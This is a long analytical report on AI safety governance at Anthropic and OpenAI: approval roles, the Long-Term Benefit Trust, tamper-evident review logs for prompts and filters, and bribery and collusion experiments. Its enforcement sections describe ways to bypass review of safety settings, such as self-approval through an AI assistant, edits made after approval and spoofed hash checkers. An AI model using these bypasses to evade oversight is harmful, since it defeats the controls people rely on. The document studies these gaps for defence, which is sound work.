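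Suppose an employee notices that a newly released model lacks a safeguard described in the last Risk Report. The policy allows such departures if Anthropic tracks and reports them, and the officer approved the release because this one seemed temporary. The employee might describe the complaint as being about the release or about the officer's reading of the rule. Only a complaint about the officer's reading clearly concerns the officer's conduct and so must go to a board member. The officer could not hide either complaint by dismissing it, because the board would hear of it in the next quarterly update. But that could take up to three months, which is a long delay if the missing safeguard was supposed to stop weapons advice.

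The policy does not require the officer to stay out of an investigation into the officer's own decision, or specify who decides whether a complaint is substantiated. It also has no special route for complaints about the chief executive. The other executive who can receive reports may not work for the officer, but probably does work for the chief executive. The simplest remedy would be to bar anyone who approved a decision from investigating a complaint about it.

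Anthropic also relies on its staff to notice problems. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until version 3.4, those other staff were also supposed to get the unredacted report. Anthropic said some information was now sensitive enough to restrict internally, especially as the company grew. The change may be sensible for security, but it means fewer people can check whether the published reasoning matches the evidence.

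Under a separate company policy, any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it will investigate appropriately and correct any violation it confirms, but the framework does not name the people who receive these reports.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the problem of comparisons

The Trust's formal role is strongest when Anthropic justifies a decision with what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose unavoidable risks. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must also cover competitors' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

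The extra approval makes sense because almost any developer can use this argument. If three companies each release a dangerous model on the grounds that the other two have one, each may be right that its own contribution is small while the total danger grows. Someone with no stake in the release is more likely to question the argument than someone who has spent months preparing the launch.

The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major role". That decision probably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls about interpretation. If the officer concludes that the role was minor, the officer and the chief executive can approve the report themselves. The board and the Trust would receive it afterwards and could object, but the model might already be in use.

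OpenAI also allows competitors' actions to affect its safeguards, but under different controls. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit what leadership may decide, but no additional person has to agree that the company has met them.

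Without its other powers, the Trust would depend on what the company's managers chose to tell it. Anthropic must brief it regularly, and the Trust can require an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and says they hold no equity in the company. The Trust itself appointed the economist Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership picks the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

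The Trust can also elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. The Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. The seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

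In principle, a Trust that opposed a change to the safety policy could replace the directors who supported it. That would be a slow and drastic way to settle a disagreement over one release, so this power probably matters more as a threat. Directors who know the Trust can remove them have a reason to take its advice seriously, even on matters where it has no veto.

The table shows how the two companies divide the roles. "Not stated" means that the company's safety framework does not assign the role. Another document might assign it, and the company's board may have general legal powers that the framework does not mention.

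| Company and decision | Proposes | Reviews | Approves | Can override | Told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release of a covered model | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Board committee has access to the process; timing not stated |
| OpenAI: change to the Preparedness Framework | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Not stated separately |
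| OpenAI: change to the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, named officers or executive leadership | Legal department runs the process | Not stated | Not stated | Two boards receive material updates, before or after not stated; public within 30 days |
| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts draft it | Other staff, usually outside experts too | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Board and Trust, then the public |
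| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Internal experts draft it | Other staff, usually outside experts too | Chief executive, officer, board and Trust | Not stated | Public |
| Anthropic: change to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and officer | Board consults the Trust | Board | Not stated | Public, by the date the change takes effect |

### Behaviour specifications

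These procedures do not cover behaviour specifications. The amendment rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to that framework and not to the Model Spec. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the board power to approve changes to the policy itself, but not to Claude's constitution. Knowing who wrote a specification would not show who controls it, because the people who draft a clause may have no power to put it into force.

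The distinction between the two kinds of document matters because a company can move a risk from one to the other. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. But the change also meant that decisions about persuasion would no longer routinely go through the Safety Advisory Group.

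The 2026 Frontier Governance Framework brings back part of the subject under another name, listing harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, as a risk. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It has set danger levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but not for manipulation, so reviewers have no published threshold for it when they judge a release.

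OpenAI can also use the Model Spec to help justify releasing a dangerous model. The company lists a specification that comprehensively rules out risky behaviour as one possible safeguard against a model that might cause harm on its own. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group recommends a release partly because the Model Spec forbids the model to work around its permissions. If someone later softens that clause and OpenAI trains the model on the new text, the facts behind the recommendation have changed. The framework covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model when they make an earlier report inapplicable, so such a change should arguably go back to the group. That depends on someone noticing that the edit to the Model Spec affects the earlier recommendation.

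These edits can be large. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. Because of this delay, reviewers can object both when the company adopts the text and when it wants to release a model trained on it. They would catch more in the second review if they tested what the model had learned from the text instead of treating the text as proof of how the model behaves.

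Once its models can automate AI research to a specified degree, Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training data or methods that conflict with Claude's constitution. These searches could reveal an engineer who quietly trained a model to behave differently. They would not catch a bad change to the constitution itself, because the training would then match the new text.

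### Should the chief executive have the last word?

One argument for giving executives the final say is speed. A committee that must consent to a release can block it by failing to meet, which OpenAI's rule against filibusters prevents. Boards may also be too slow for technical questions. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it decided against having the board approve evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often.

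OpenAI could still act quickly without leaving leadership free to ignore an objection. It could give the Safety Advisory Group a veto that lapses after, say, two days. It already has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the group can process a report quickly and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

Speed also matters more for stopping a model than for releasing one. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, an automated system alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model in training or testing has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity, and they don't have to wait for the chief executive. A company could keep this rule for pauses and require a second approval to restart or release a model.

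Boards can sometimes act fairly quickly too. Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026, and issued four more versions by July 8. If the board approved each one, as the current rule requires, it did so about once every five weeks. Some of the changes were only clarifications, though, and directors would be under more pressure if they had to decide on a release a few days before a rival's launch.

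A better argument for executive authority is that it makes one person answerable. When five people approve a decision that goes wrong, each can say the others were satisfied. If the chief executive decides, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. This works only if people can find out who made the decision. OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone else to decide, and TNW noted that the company had not said who decided to slow down work on its next model in August 2026.

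The main argument against letting a chief executive decide is that he or she is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. A chief executive can see what a delayed launch costs, but not the disaster that the delay prevented. Anthropic acknowledges this conflict in its filing. It warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts shareholders in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. Executives who are willing to do this may still find it easier if someone else has the power to require it.

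The harm from overriding objections depends on whether the chief executive can tell mistaken objections from sound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advisory group objects to 80% of unsafe releases and, by mistake, to 10% of safe ones, and that the chief executive accepts all its favourable recommendations. If the group's objections were binding, 20% of unsafe releases would go ahead. If the chief executive instead overrides a quarter of the objections at random, that share doubles to 40%: the 20% the group missed plus a quarter of the 80% it caught. The share of safe releases wrongly stopped falls only from 10% to 7.5%.

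A chief executive who overrode only the mistaken objections would do much better than this, because no additional unsafe releases would get through. But the chief executive would need to know something that the group did not. This is plausible for questions about customers, competitors or the cost of a delay, but less so for whether a safeguard against biological weapons works. A possible compromise, which neither company's published rules adopt, is therefore to make the group's technical findings binding and let leadership decide only whether the benefits justify the risks that the group has described.

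Anthropic recommends that all AI developers go further. It recommends that outside bodies judge whether developers' arguments for the safety of their systems are adequate, probably through regulation in the long run. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends internal controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on using them. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

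## How reviews are enforced and recorded

A rule that two executives must both approve a report works only if people follow it. System prompts and filter settings are policies in the form of files, so the software that stores and deploys them can enforce review by rejecting any version that a second person has not approved.

### Stopping one person from changing a file alone

Engineers usually keep such files in a repository, which stores past versions and records who made each change. The version in use is on the main branch. To raise a filter's threshold, an engineer edits a copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the copy into the main branch. *About protected branches*, from the documentation of the widely used hosting service GitHub, describes how an administrator can make the service reject any change to the main branch that does not come through a pull request with the required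 number of approvals.

Any colleague with write access could give that approval, including one who knows nothing about biological weapons. GitHub's *About code owners* describes how to require particular reviewers for particular files. Each line of a file called CODEOWNERS assigns files to people or teams, and an administrator can require an owner's approval for any change to an owned file. This is easy to set up wrongly. If the company puts the safety team and the product team on the same line, approval from either is enough. If several lines match a file, only the last one counts. So if one line gives the filters folder to the safety team and a later line gives all settings files to the product team, the safety team doesn't own the settings files in its folder. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner. Otherwise an engineer could remove the safety team from it in one pull request and loosen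 the filter in the next, with a friendly colleague approving both.

GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests (*Approving a pull request with required reviews*). An engineer could get around this by asking an AI assistant to write a change and then approving it as if it were someone else's work. GitHub blocks this for its own assistant, Copilot, by preventing whoever assigned the task from approving the result. Copilot's reviews also do not count towards the required number. Scripts offered a similar loophole. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that stops its automation service from supplying a required approval, but left such approvals on by default to avoid breaking customers' existing processes (GitHub, 2022).

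An engineer could get approval for a threshold of 0.82, then change it to 0.90 just before merging. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns of this "just-in-time attack" and advises cancelling approvals whenever someone edits the change. GitHub offers this as an option, along with a looser one that keeps earlier approvals but requires someone other than the last editor to approve the latest version.

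It matters little who merges a change if its author cannot approve it, a maintainer must do so, and new edits remove the approval. A proposed addition to the docs of GitLab, a hosting company, stated that authors cannot merge their own changes. The person proposing it thought the rule unnecessary because GitLab already had these other safeguards.

### Deploying only approved versions

Protecting the file achieves little if an engineer can deploy a different one. The controls described in GitHub's *Deployments and environments* let a company restrict deployment to protected branches and require approval from one of up to six listed people or teams. A separate setting stops whoever started a deployment from approving it. However, if a repository has no protected branches, the "protected branches only" setting lets every branch deploy.

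Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a stricter system for programs that run on Borg, the software that runs Google's services. At least one engineer other than the author must approve most source code. An isolated system then builds the program and signs a certificate identifying the source files used. When someone tries to start the program, Borg checks the certificate against the service's policy. If the check fails, Borg does not start the program or issue the credentials it would need to reach other services and their data, even if the person normally has permission to start it.

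Google contributed ideas from this system to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard. The first of SLSA's four Source levels requires version control. Level 2 adds a permanent history and evidence of how each version came about, recorded at the time. Level 3 requires the organisation to enforce its own stated controls continuously, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

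Level 4 approval applies only to the final version and to one context. A system prompt that two people approved for internal testing would need another approval before it went live. SLSA also requires the system to show reviewers clearly what they would be accepting. This is harder for a prompt than for most code, because it is hard to tell from the words how they will affect the model. For example, only a broader set of tests revealed the harm done by Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code. Reviewers of prompts therefore need test results as well as the edited text.

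Some evidence suggests that AI companies use such controls, though mostly for other assets. In a non-binding plan published in October 2024, Anthropic said it would draw on frameworks such as SLSA, and would use mandatory code review and authorisation by several people to limit access to model weights. It did not say whether system prompts and filter settings count as code for this purpose.

### Administrators, late values and emergencies

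GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection by default and lets them force deployments. A company can switch off both exemptions, but any administrator able to do this can usually undo it. At Google, a change to a service's deployment policy is itself a code change that needs review. SLSA instead makes lapses visible. If someone disables a control and a new version enters the branch, the organisation can claim unbroken enforcement only from a later version onward.

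A reviewer on GitHub can block a pull request by requesting changes. If that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless an administrator has restricted who may do so. The author would still need the required number of approvals, but the reviewer who objected would not have to be one of the approvers.

Review can also miss values that the service picks up afterwards. The reviewed file might set a threshold of 0.80, while the running service replaces it with 0.90 from a database or control panel. A prompt template might also contain a blank that the service fills with unreviewed instructions. Google closes part of this gap by putting settings supplied at deployment through the same review as code, but values that a service fetches later need a separate control.

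Google also exempts some work that it says is unsuited to human review before deployment, notably the repeated small changes involved in developing machine-learning code. It says it uses other controls for this work but does not describe them. SLSA allows permanent exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software components. The definition excludes automation that one person can influence alone, so an AI agent that rewrites prompts on a single engineer's instructions should not qualify.

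Emergencies need a faster process. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would keep the ability to adjust the model's prompting if it could not immediately patch a new way of getting round its safeguards. Such a change could come too late if it had to wait a day for a reviewer. At Google, a developer can override the deployment check in an emergency by giving a written justification. The system logs the justification with a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google then checks daily for emergency versions that are still running. Google's cloud customers have a similar override. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* calls it "breakglass" and explains that it marks the deployment in the audit logs so that staff can review it afterwards.

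Google's description does not set a deadline for this later review. An AI company could set one by making emergency changes expire after, say, 24 hours unless a second person approves them. This works well for a change that loosened a filter. But if the change stopped a model from giving dangerous advice, expiry would bring the danger back, so the system should refer the change to a more senior approver instead.

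### The review record of one change

The table shows a possible review record for raising the threshold of a weapons filter from 0.80 to 0.90. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Block messages that score above 0.90 instead of 0.80 |
| Proposer | Hale, product engineer |
| Reason | The filter blocks too many students' biology questions |
| Test results | Of 1,000 harmless questions, the filter blocks 21 instead of 62. Of 500 dangerous requests, it misses 32 instead of 19 |
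| Reviewer | Moreno, biosecurity analyst |
| Objection | Of the 13 newly missed requests, 9 are not in English. Retrain the filter first |
| Approver | Iyer, head of safeguards, who overrides the objection because a retrained filter is due in two weeks |
| Time | Proposed June 1, 10:05; reviewed June 2, 15:40; approved June 3, 09:15; live June 3, 11:00 |
| Version hash | 4e7b |
| Expiry | June 17, when the threshold returns to 0.80 unless someone else approves an extension |
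| Rollback plan | The engineer on duty can restore 0.80 alone, and must do so if staff confirm three dangerous answers in a day |

The version hash is a code that a program calculates from the contents of the settings file (real hashes are much longer than the one in this example). Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Iyer's approval of a threshold of 0.90 therefore cannot be passed off as approval of 0.95.

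The test results let an auditor judge the decision as well as confirm that someone made it. If real messages resembled the test questions and one in 10,000 were dangerous, the new threshold would let through about 41,000 more harmless messages per million, along with two or three more dangerous ones. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what the model would say in reply, which the record should arguably also cover.

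Published lists of what to log tend to be narrower. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance that requires logs of AI agents' actions to include the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data used, the operation, the result of the policy check and a tamper-evident timestamp. None of these fields would hold Moreno's objection. The guidance also sensibly requires systems to create each record as the event happens rather than reconstruct it afterwards, when people already know the outcome.

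### Making deletions visible

If Hale's change later caused harm, someone might want to delete the record. A hash chain makes this detectable. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, and the system then calculates a hash of the whole new record, including that link. Here are three consecutive records with invented four-character hashes:

| Record | Change | Hash of previous record | Own hash |
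|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Reword a greeting | c07e | 9a1f |
| 42 | Raise the threshold to 0.90 | 9a1f | 5d3b |
| 43 | Add a helpline number | 5d3b | e820 |

If someone deletes record 42, record 43 still contains record 42's hash, 5d3b, but the record now before it is record 41, whose hash is 9a1f. Anyone who checks the chain will see the mismatch and know that something is missing. The person who deleted the record could edit record 43 to contain 9a1f, but this would change record 43's own hash from e820 and break the link from record 44. To hide the deletion, they would have to recalculate every later hash, and even that would fail if an outsider had kept a copy of one of the originals.

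*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested software that builds hash chains. The software detected every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials and took tens of microseconds per event. The perfect score follows from how hash chains work, so it is mainly evidence that the software has no obvious bugs. The result is for a "sealed" log, one whose end is already fixed.

An unsealed log is weaker because someone can delete its latest records without detection. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a system for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, notes that its hash chain detects edited or reordered records but accepts an empty log or one missing its last records. In the example, someone could delete both records 42 and 43 and leave a valid chain that ends at 41. Regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside the team addresses this weakness.

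### Signatures and public logs

A hash chain does not show who wrote a record, so Iyer can sign her approval with a private key, a secret number that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A log administrator could then delete her approval but not forge one. Iyer could still put a false date on her approval, so a separate service can sign the hash together with the time. *Mandato* (2026) notes that qualified timestamps of this kind carry a legal presumption of integrity under European Union rules.

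A signature confirms only that a trusted key signed the item, as the payments company Block's *Kube Policies BinAuthz* points out. To show that two people approved a version, the system must also check signed statements about how that version was produced.

A Merkle tree lets an outside auditor confirm that a record is in the log without seeing all the others. The log hashes each record, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, works through a tree with seven records. To prove that the fourth is included, the log supplies three hashes: that of the third record, the joint hash of the first two, and the joint hash of the last three. The auditor hashes the fourth record, hashes the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash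 equals the root. For a million records, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

The tree can also show whether anyone has changed earlier records. For example, an auditor who kept the root from when the log held four records can combine it with the joint hash of the three newer records. The result should match the current root, but it won't if anyone has altered one of the first four records.

Certificate Transparency uses these trees to log the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The organisations that issue certificates sometimes give one to the wrong party. The logs let a bank, for example, discover that someone has obtained a certificate for its address, but as Laurie and colleagues say, they do not prevent the error. The designers intend browsers to eventually reject unlogged certificates, which would in effect force issuers to log them all. An AI company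 could do the same by having its service refuse any system prompt that lacks a receipt from the log.

A dishonest operator could show the public one version of a log and an auditor another. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other work and advise treating each log as a trusted third party. The usual solution is to have independent "witnesses" check the log, as Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes.

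Sigstore, a project for signing software, runs a public log of statements about how developers built and released their programs. According to Sigstore's *Rekor*, auditors can check that nobody has changed or removed entries, and developers can watch for entries made in their name. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes such logs as tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. The rekor-monitor tool saves a checkpoint of the log and later tests whether the current log is consistent with it.

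Trail of Bits, a security firm, notes that a thief who takes over a developer's identity can sign a malicious release and log it properly, so an entry's presence in the log does not make it trustworthy. The log helps the developer only if they notice the unexpected entry, which can be hard in practice. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that scanning the older version of Sigstore's log for one project's entries ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Scans of the new version are about 100 times faster, so a single process can keep up.

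An AI company could use a public log without publishing its review records, by publishing only the log's root hash each day and showing individual records to auditors. Each record should include a random number, because otherwise an outsider who saw the record's hash could guess likely contents ("threshold 0.90") and test each guess.

### What a log cannot prove

Moreno's signature does not show that she read the change, since she might have approved it in four seconds. The times in the record are some evidence of whether she read it, and a written assessment is harder to fake than a click, but neither is proof.

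Hale's stated reason may not be the real one. Hale might care less about students than about a quarterly sales target. This is one reason to record test results, since other people can repeat the tests whatever Hale's motive was.

A log also cannot show that it is complete. An engineer may have changed the live service without creating a record, or a crash may have destroyed the record just after the change took effect. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies the crash problem by measuring how a system confirms that it has stored a decision and recovers the record later. A company can reduce the risk of losing a record in a crash by storing it safely before the change takes effect.

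The company has to check the running system to find changes that nobody logged. A separate program can hash the prompt or settings in use and compare the result with the hashes of approved versions. It must include values that the service inserts at runtime, or it could confirm that the file contains the approved value of 0.80 while the filter uses 0.90. For prompts that include the date or the user's name, the program can hash the template and check the inserted parts separately.

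An engineer who controls both the service and the checker that reports its hash could defeat the comparison by making the checker report an approved hash, so a different team should run the checker. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a stronger check for AI agents, in which an agent would use protected hardware or a cryptographic method to prove that it ran code whose hash matches an audited version.

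### Calculating the unreviewed-change rate

These comparisons can be used to calculate the unreviewed-change rate, which is the share of changes that went live without prior approval from someone other than the author. Suppose a company makes 200 changes to its filters and prompts in a month. For 188 of them, the running version matches one that someone other than the author approved beforehand. Another 7 were emergency changes that a colleague reviewed the next day, and 5 have no approval at all. The rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%. Counting only the 5 changes with no approval would give 2.5%, but would hide how often staff use the emergency route.

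Google checks running programs at least once a day. A daily check could miss a setting that someone changed at noon and restored at five, so it is better to record the hash every time the service loads new settings.

A company could also lower its rate of unreviewed changes, without becoming any safer, by sending 2,000 trivial edits through review. The same 12 unreviewed changes would then make up about 0.5% of all changes. Reporting separate rates for prompts, filters and other rules would make this harder, and so would recording how long each unreviewed change stayed in force.

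*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their deployed models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system answering a request was the one in the safety tests. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list matching general model names to the exact versions behind them. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. One researcher did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only what the companies disclose, so some may well compare their deployed and tested versions internally.

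### What companies publish about their changes

Anthropic keeps a public page of versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with dated explanations. As of its May 26, 2026 update, the page listed seven revisions since the original. Four came with a redline, a copy that marks every altered word, but versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0 did not. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline might have been unreadable, but readers also need the most help finding what was removed in that revision. The company described version 2.1 as "minor updates", although it added a danger threshold for weapons and split another in two.

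The page is still unusually informative. In 2024, Anthropic admitted there that it had several times failed to follow its own policy exactly. Some tests finished three days late, and others lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities. In April 2026, it clarified two passages that readers had found ambiguous, so publishing the text brought in extra reviewers. But the page does not include who drafted each change, who objected or which proposals failed.

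OpenAI promises a changelog for its Frontier Governance Framework that gives reasons for material updates, which would be more informative than a list of versions. But readers may see those reasons only after an update has taken effect, and OpenAI does not promise to include objections. Anyone can find a softened clause by comparing two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, but they can't tell from the comparison who wanted the change or what the alternatives were.

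Published system prompts, such as Anthropic's, are more direct evidence of how a running product is instructed. xAI began publishing Grok's after an unauthorised change in 2025. Readers still have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Researchers who want prompts from other companies often rely on leaks. *AISPA* (2026) analysed public collections of leaked and disclosed prompts, and acknowledges that it could not confirm whether they matched the versions in use. It adds that the collections may overrepresent products whose prompts are easy to extract.

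A list of adopted changes does not show whether reviewers objected to them. If reviewers opposed 30 of 100 changes and management overruled them each time, the public changelog would look the same as if they had approved all 100. It would also omit proposals that management rejected, such as one to tighten a filter. A company could publish yearly counts of objections, overrides and rejected proposals without revealing what they were about.

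### The costs of detailed records

Publishing some records would help attackers. Moreno's objection, for example, reveals that the filter is weaker in languages other than English, which someone seeking weapons advice could exploit. The company can give such details to auditors immediately and publish them after fixing the weakness. A public root hash would let readers confirm that nobody had rewritten the record in the meantime.

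Records may contain personal data, such as a user's message that prompted a change. *PerceptFence* handles this by logging decisions without the text or speech they were based on, though this leaves an auditor with less evidence to check. SLSA allows organisations to erase material from a repository's history only to meet legal or privacy requirements. It recommends logging the removal and requiring an administrator and another trusted person to carry it out.

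A detailed record could hurt the company in court. If an attacker used advice that got past the loosened filter, the victims' lawyers would want to show that Iyer had read a specific warning and gone ahead. Executives may therefore prefer not to have warnings in writing. But the same record would show that she considered the objection, set an expiry date and arranged a quick way to reverse the change. Without the record, the company would have trouble proving that it took any care, and emails about the warning might exist anyway.

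People also write differently when they expect a judge or a journalist to read it. Moreno might write "some concerns about coverage" and explain the real problem by phone, leaving the log with an objection that nobody could evaluate later. Forms that ask for the failed test and a yes-or-no recommendation can help a little. Staff could then keep their rougher discussion elsewhere, but the log would lose some of the reasoning.

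Signing makes people accountable but also exposes them to pressure. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger for recording the public's influence on AI systems, warns that signatures create privacy and coercion risks. It therefore allows people to sign under pseudonyms or have a steward sign. An AI company could similarly attribute an objection to "biosecurity reviewer 2" and let only auditors see the name. However, if the team had only two biosecurity reviewers, colleagues could easily guess who objected.

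Enforcing and recording reviews takes little computing power, but people spend considerable time writing the records. If every reworded greeting needed test results, a rollback plan and a written assessment, reviewers would soon paste in the same text every time. For a greeting, the names of the proposer and approver, the time and the version hash are probably enough.

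## Experiments on two-person approval and on AI reviewers

Software can require a second signature, but it cannot make the second person object when they should. Experiments have tested how second deciders and second checkers behave when they are offered bribes, can misreport dice rolls or have to check drug doses. None of these tasks closely matches approving a safety policy, so the results apply better in some respects than in others.

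### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested whether bribes work less often when two officials must agree to them. The 192 participants, at the University of Munich, each played a briber or an official for ten rounds, following instructions that made no mention of bribery. In each round the briber could offer up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could either do the briber a favour or keep the money and do nothing. The favour gave the briber 16 units and cost the official 4, but it took 24 units from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

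In some sessions two officials decided together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they could not agree after that, the favour did not go ahead, so each official had a veto.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible deals. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed to only about 6%. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split the bribe and the cost of the favour. Larger bribes do not explain the higher rate for pairs. Bribers offered more to pairs who had to split the money, but when each official received the full bribe, offers were barely higher than those to lone officials.

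Schikora's explanation is that two people were better at working out how to earn more. In any one round, an official earns most by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return. Over ten rounds with the same briber, this is a mistake, because a briber who gets nothing has little reason to keep paying. Pairs seem to have understood this more often than individuals did, and in their messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for the people who lost money.

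The pairs were therefore not necessarily more dishonest. When a lone official took the bribe but didn't grant the favour, the deal counted as failed, even though the official had acted dishonestly. But pairs granted the favour more reliably, and the favour was what hurt outsiders most.

The officials in the experiment had no professional duty to refuse and could not be caught, so their only reason to say no was the harm to others. Someone approving a safety policy at an AI company might also lose a job or a reputation. The experiment is most relevant to a reviewer who shares the author's launch bonus and expects to work with the same people for years.

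A smaller experiment suggests that two-person approval is less effective against bribery when the two people can talk first. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, put 177 participants into groups of one firm and two officials, reshuffled after each of five rounds. A bribe worked only if both officials accepted it. In one version the officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding, and in the other they could not. Individual officials accepted bribes about equally often, 52% with the chat and 50% without it, but both officials accepted 41% of bribes with the chat and 25% without it.

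Without the chat, both officials accepted the bribe 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently (0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25). With the chat, independent decisions would have given 27%. Talking hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made the two agree more often. They also rejected more bribes together, 38% with the chat against 25% without it. A veto helps only when one official rejects a bribe the other would accept, and this happened much less often after a chat.

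This evidence is weak because participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper. The statistical test also seems to treat every bribe as a separate observation, although the same people decided on several. Still, the result is another reason to record each reviewer's verdict before the reviewers discuss the change.

Two other experiments that Horten describes fit the same pattern. In one, run in China and Germany, groups of three who could talk were no less corrupt than individuals. In the other, two people on the briber's side had to agree before paying and could not talk to each other. Bribes fell over repeated rounds, but not in a single round. The experiments differ in other ways, so talking may not explain the different results.

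Another approach is to give the second person a separate job. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 participants in nine countries, in which a monitor might detect, report and penalise a bribe. Bribery fell substantially when there was a monitor, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. In Munich, by contrast, the second official could profit from the deal. A reviewer on the product team with a stake in the launch is in much the same position as that official, while a reviewer in another department whose job is to report problems is more like the monitor.

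### Pairs who profit from the same lie

A reviewer often sees the author's claim before checking it, and may benefit if the claim holds up. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, reproduced this situation with dice. They put 280 people in Germany into pairs for 20 rounds. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a number. In the main version, if the numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Otherwise, neither received anything.

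Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time. The pairs in this version reported matches 81.5% of the time, and half of the second players claimed a match in all 20 rounds. Another 36 people played both parts alone and reported matches 55% of the time, so people lied more with a partner than by themselves.

When the experimenters then paid the second player a flat €1, matches fell to about 42%, and the money lost to lying fell by 78%. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though only the second player could produce a match. So removing a reviewer's stake in the outcome should help, but many second players lied even when only their partner gained.

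Part of the problem may be a partner's bad example rather than the shared reward. In *The bad consequences of teamwork*, by Weisel, Zultan and colleagues, some players again saw their partner's report but earned money only from their own. They were about as dishonest on average as players whose reports had to match. The shared reward still had an effect, since fewer pairs contained two honest players when the reports had to match. At a company, a reviewer who sees colleagues approve changes without checking them might start to do the same, even with nothing to gain from a particular launch.

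*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. On a scale where 0% means honesty and 100% means the most profitable lie, the average treatment scored about 36%. In the dice game with equal pay, second players reported matches 52% of the time, well above the honest rate but well below the 81.5% in the original experiment.

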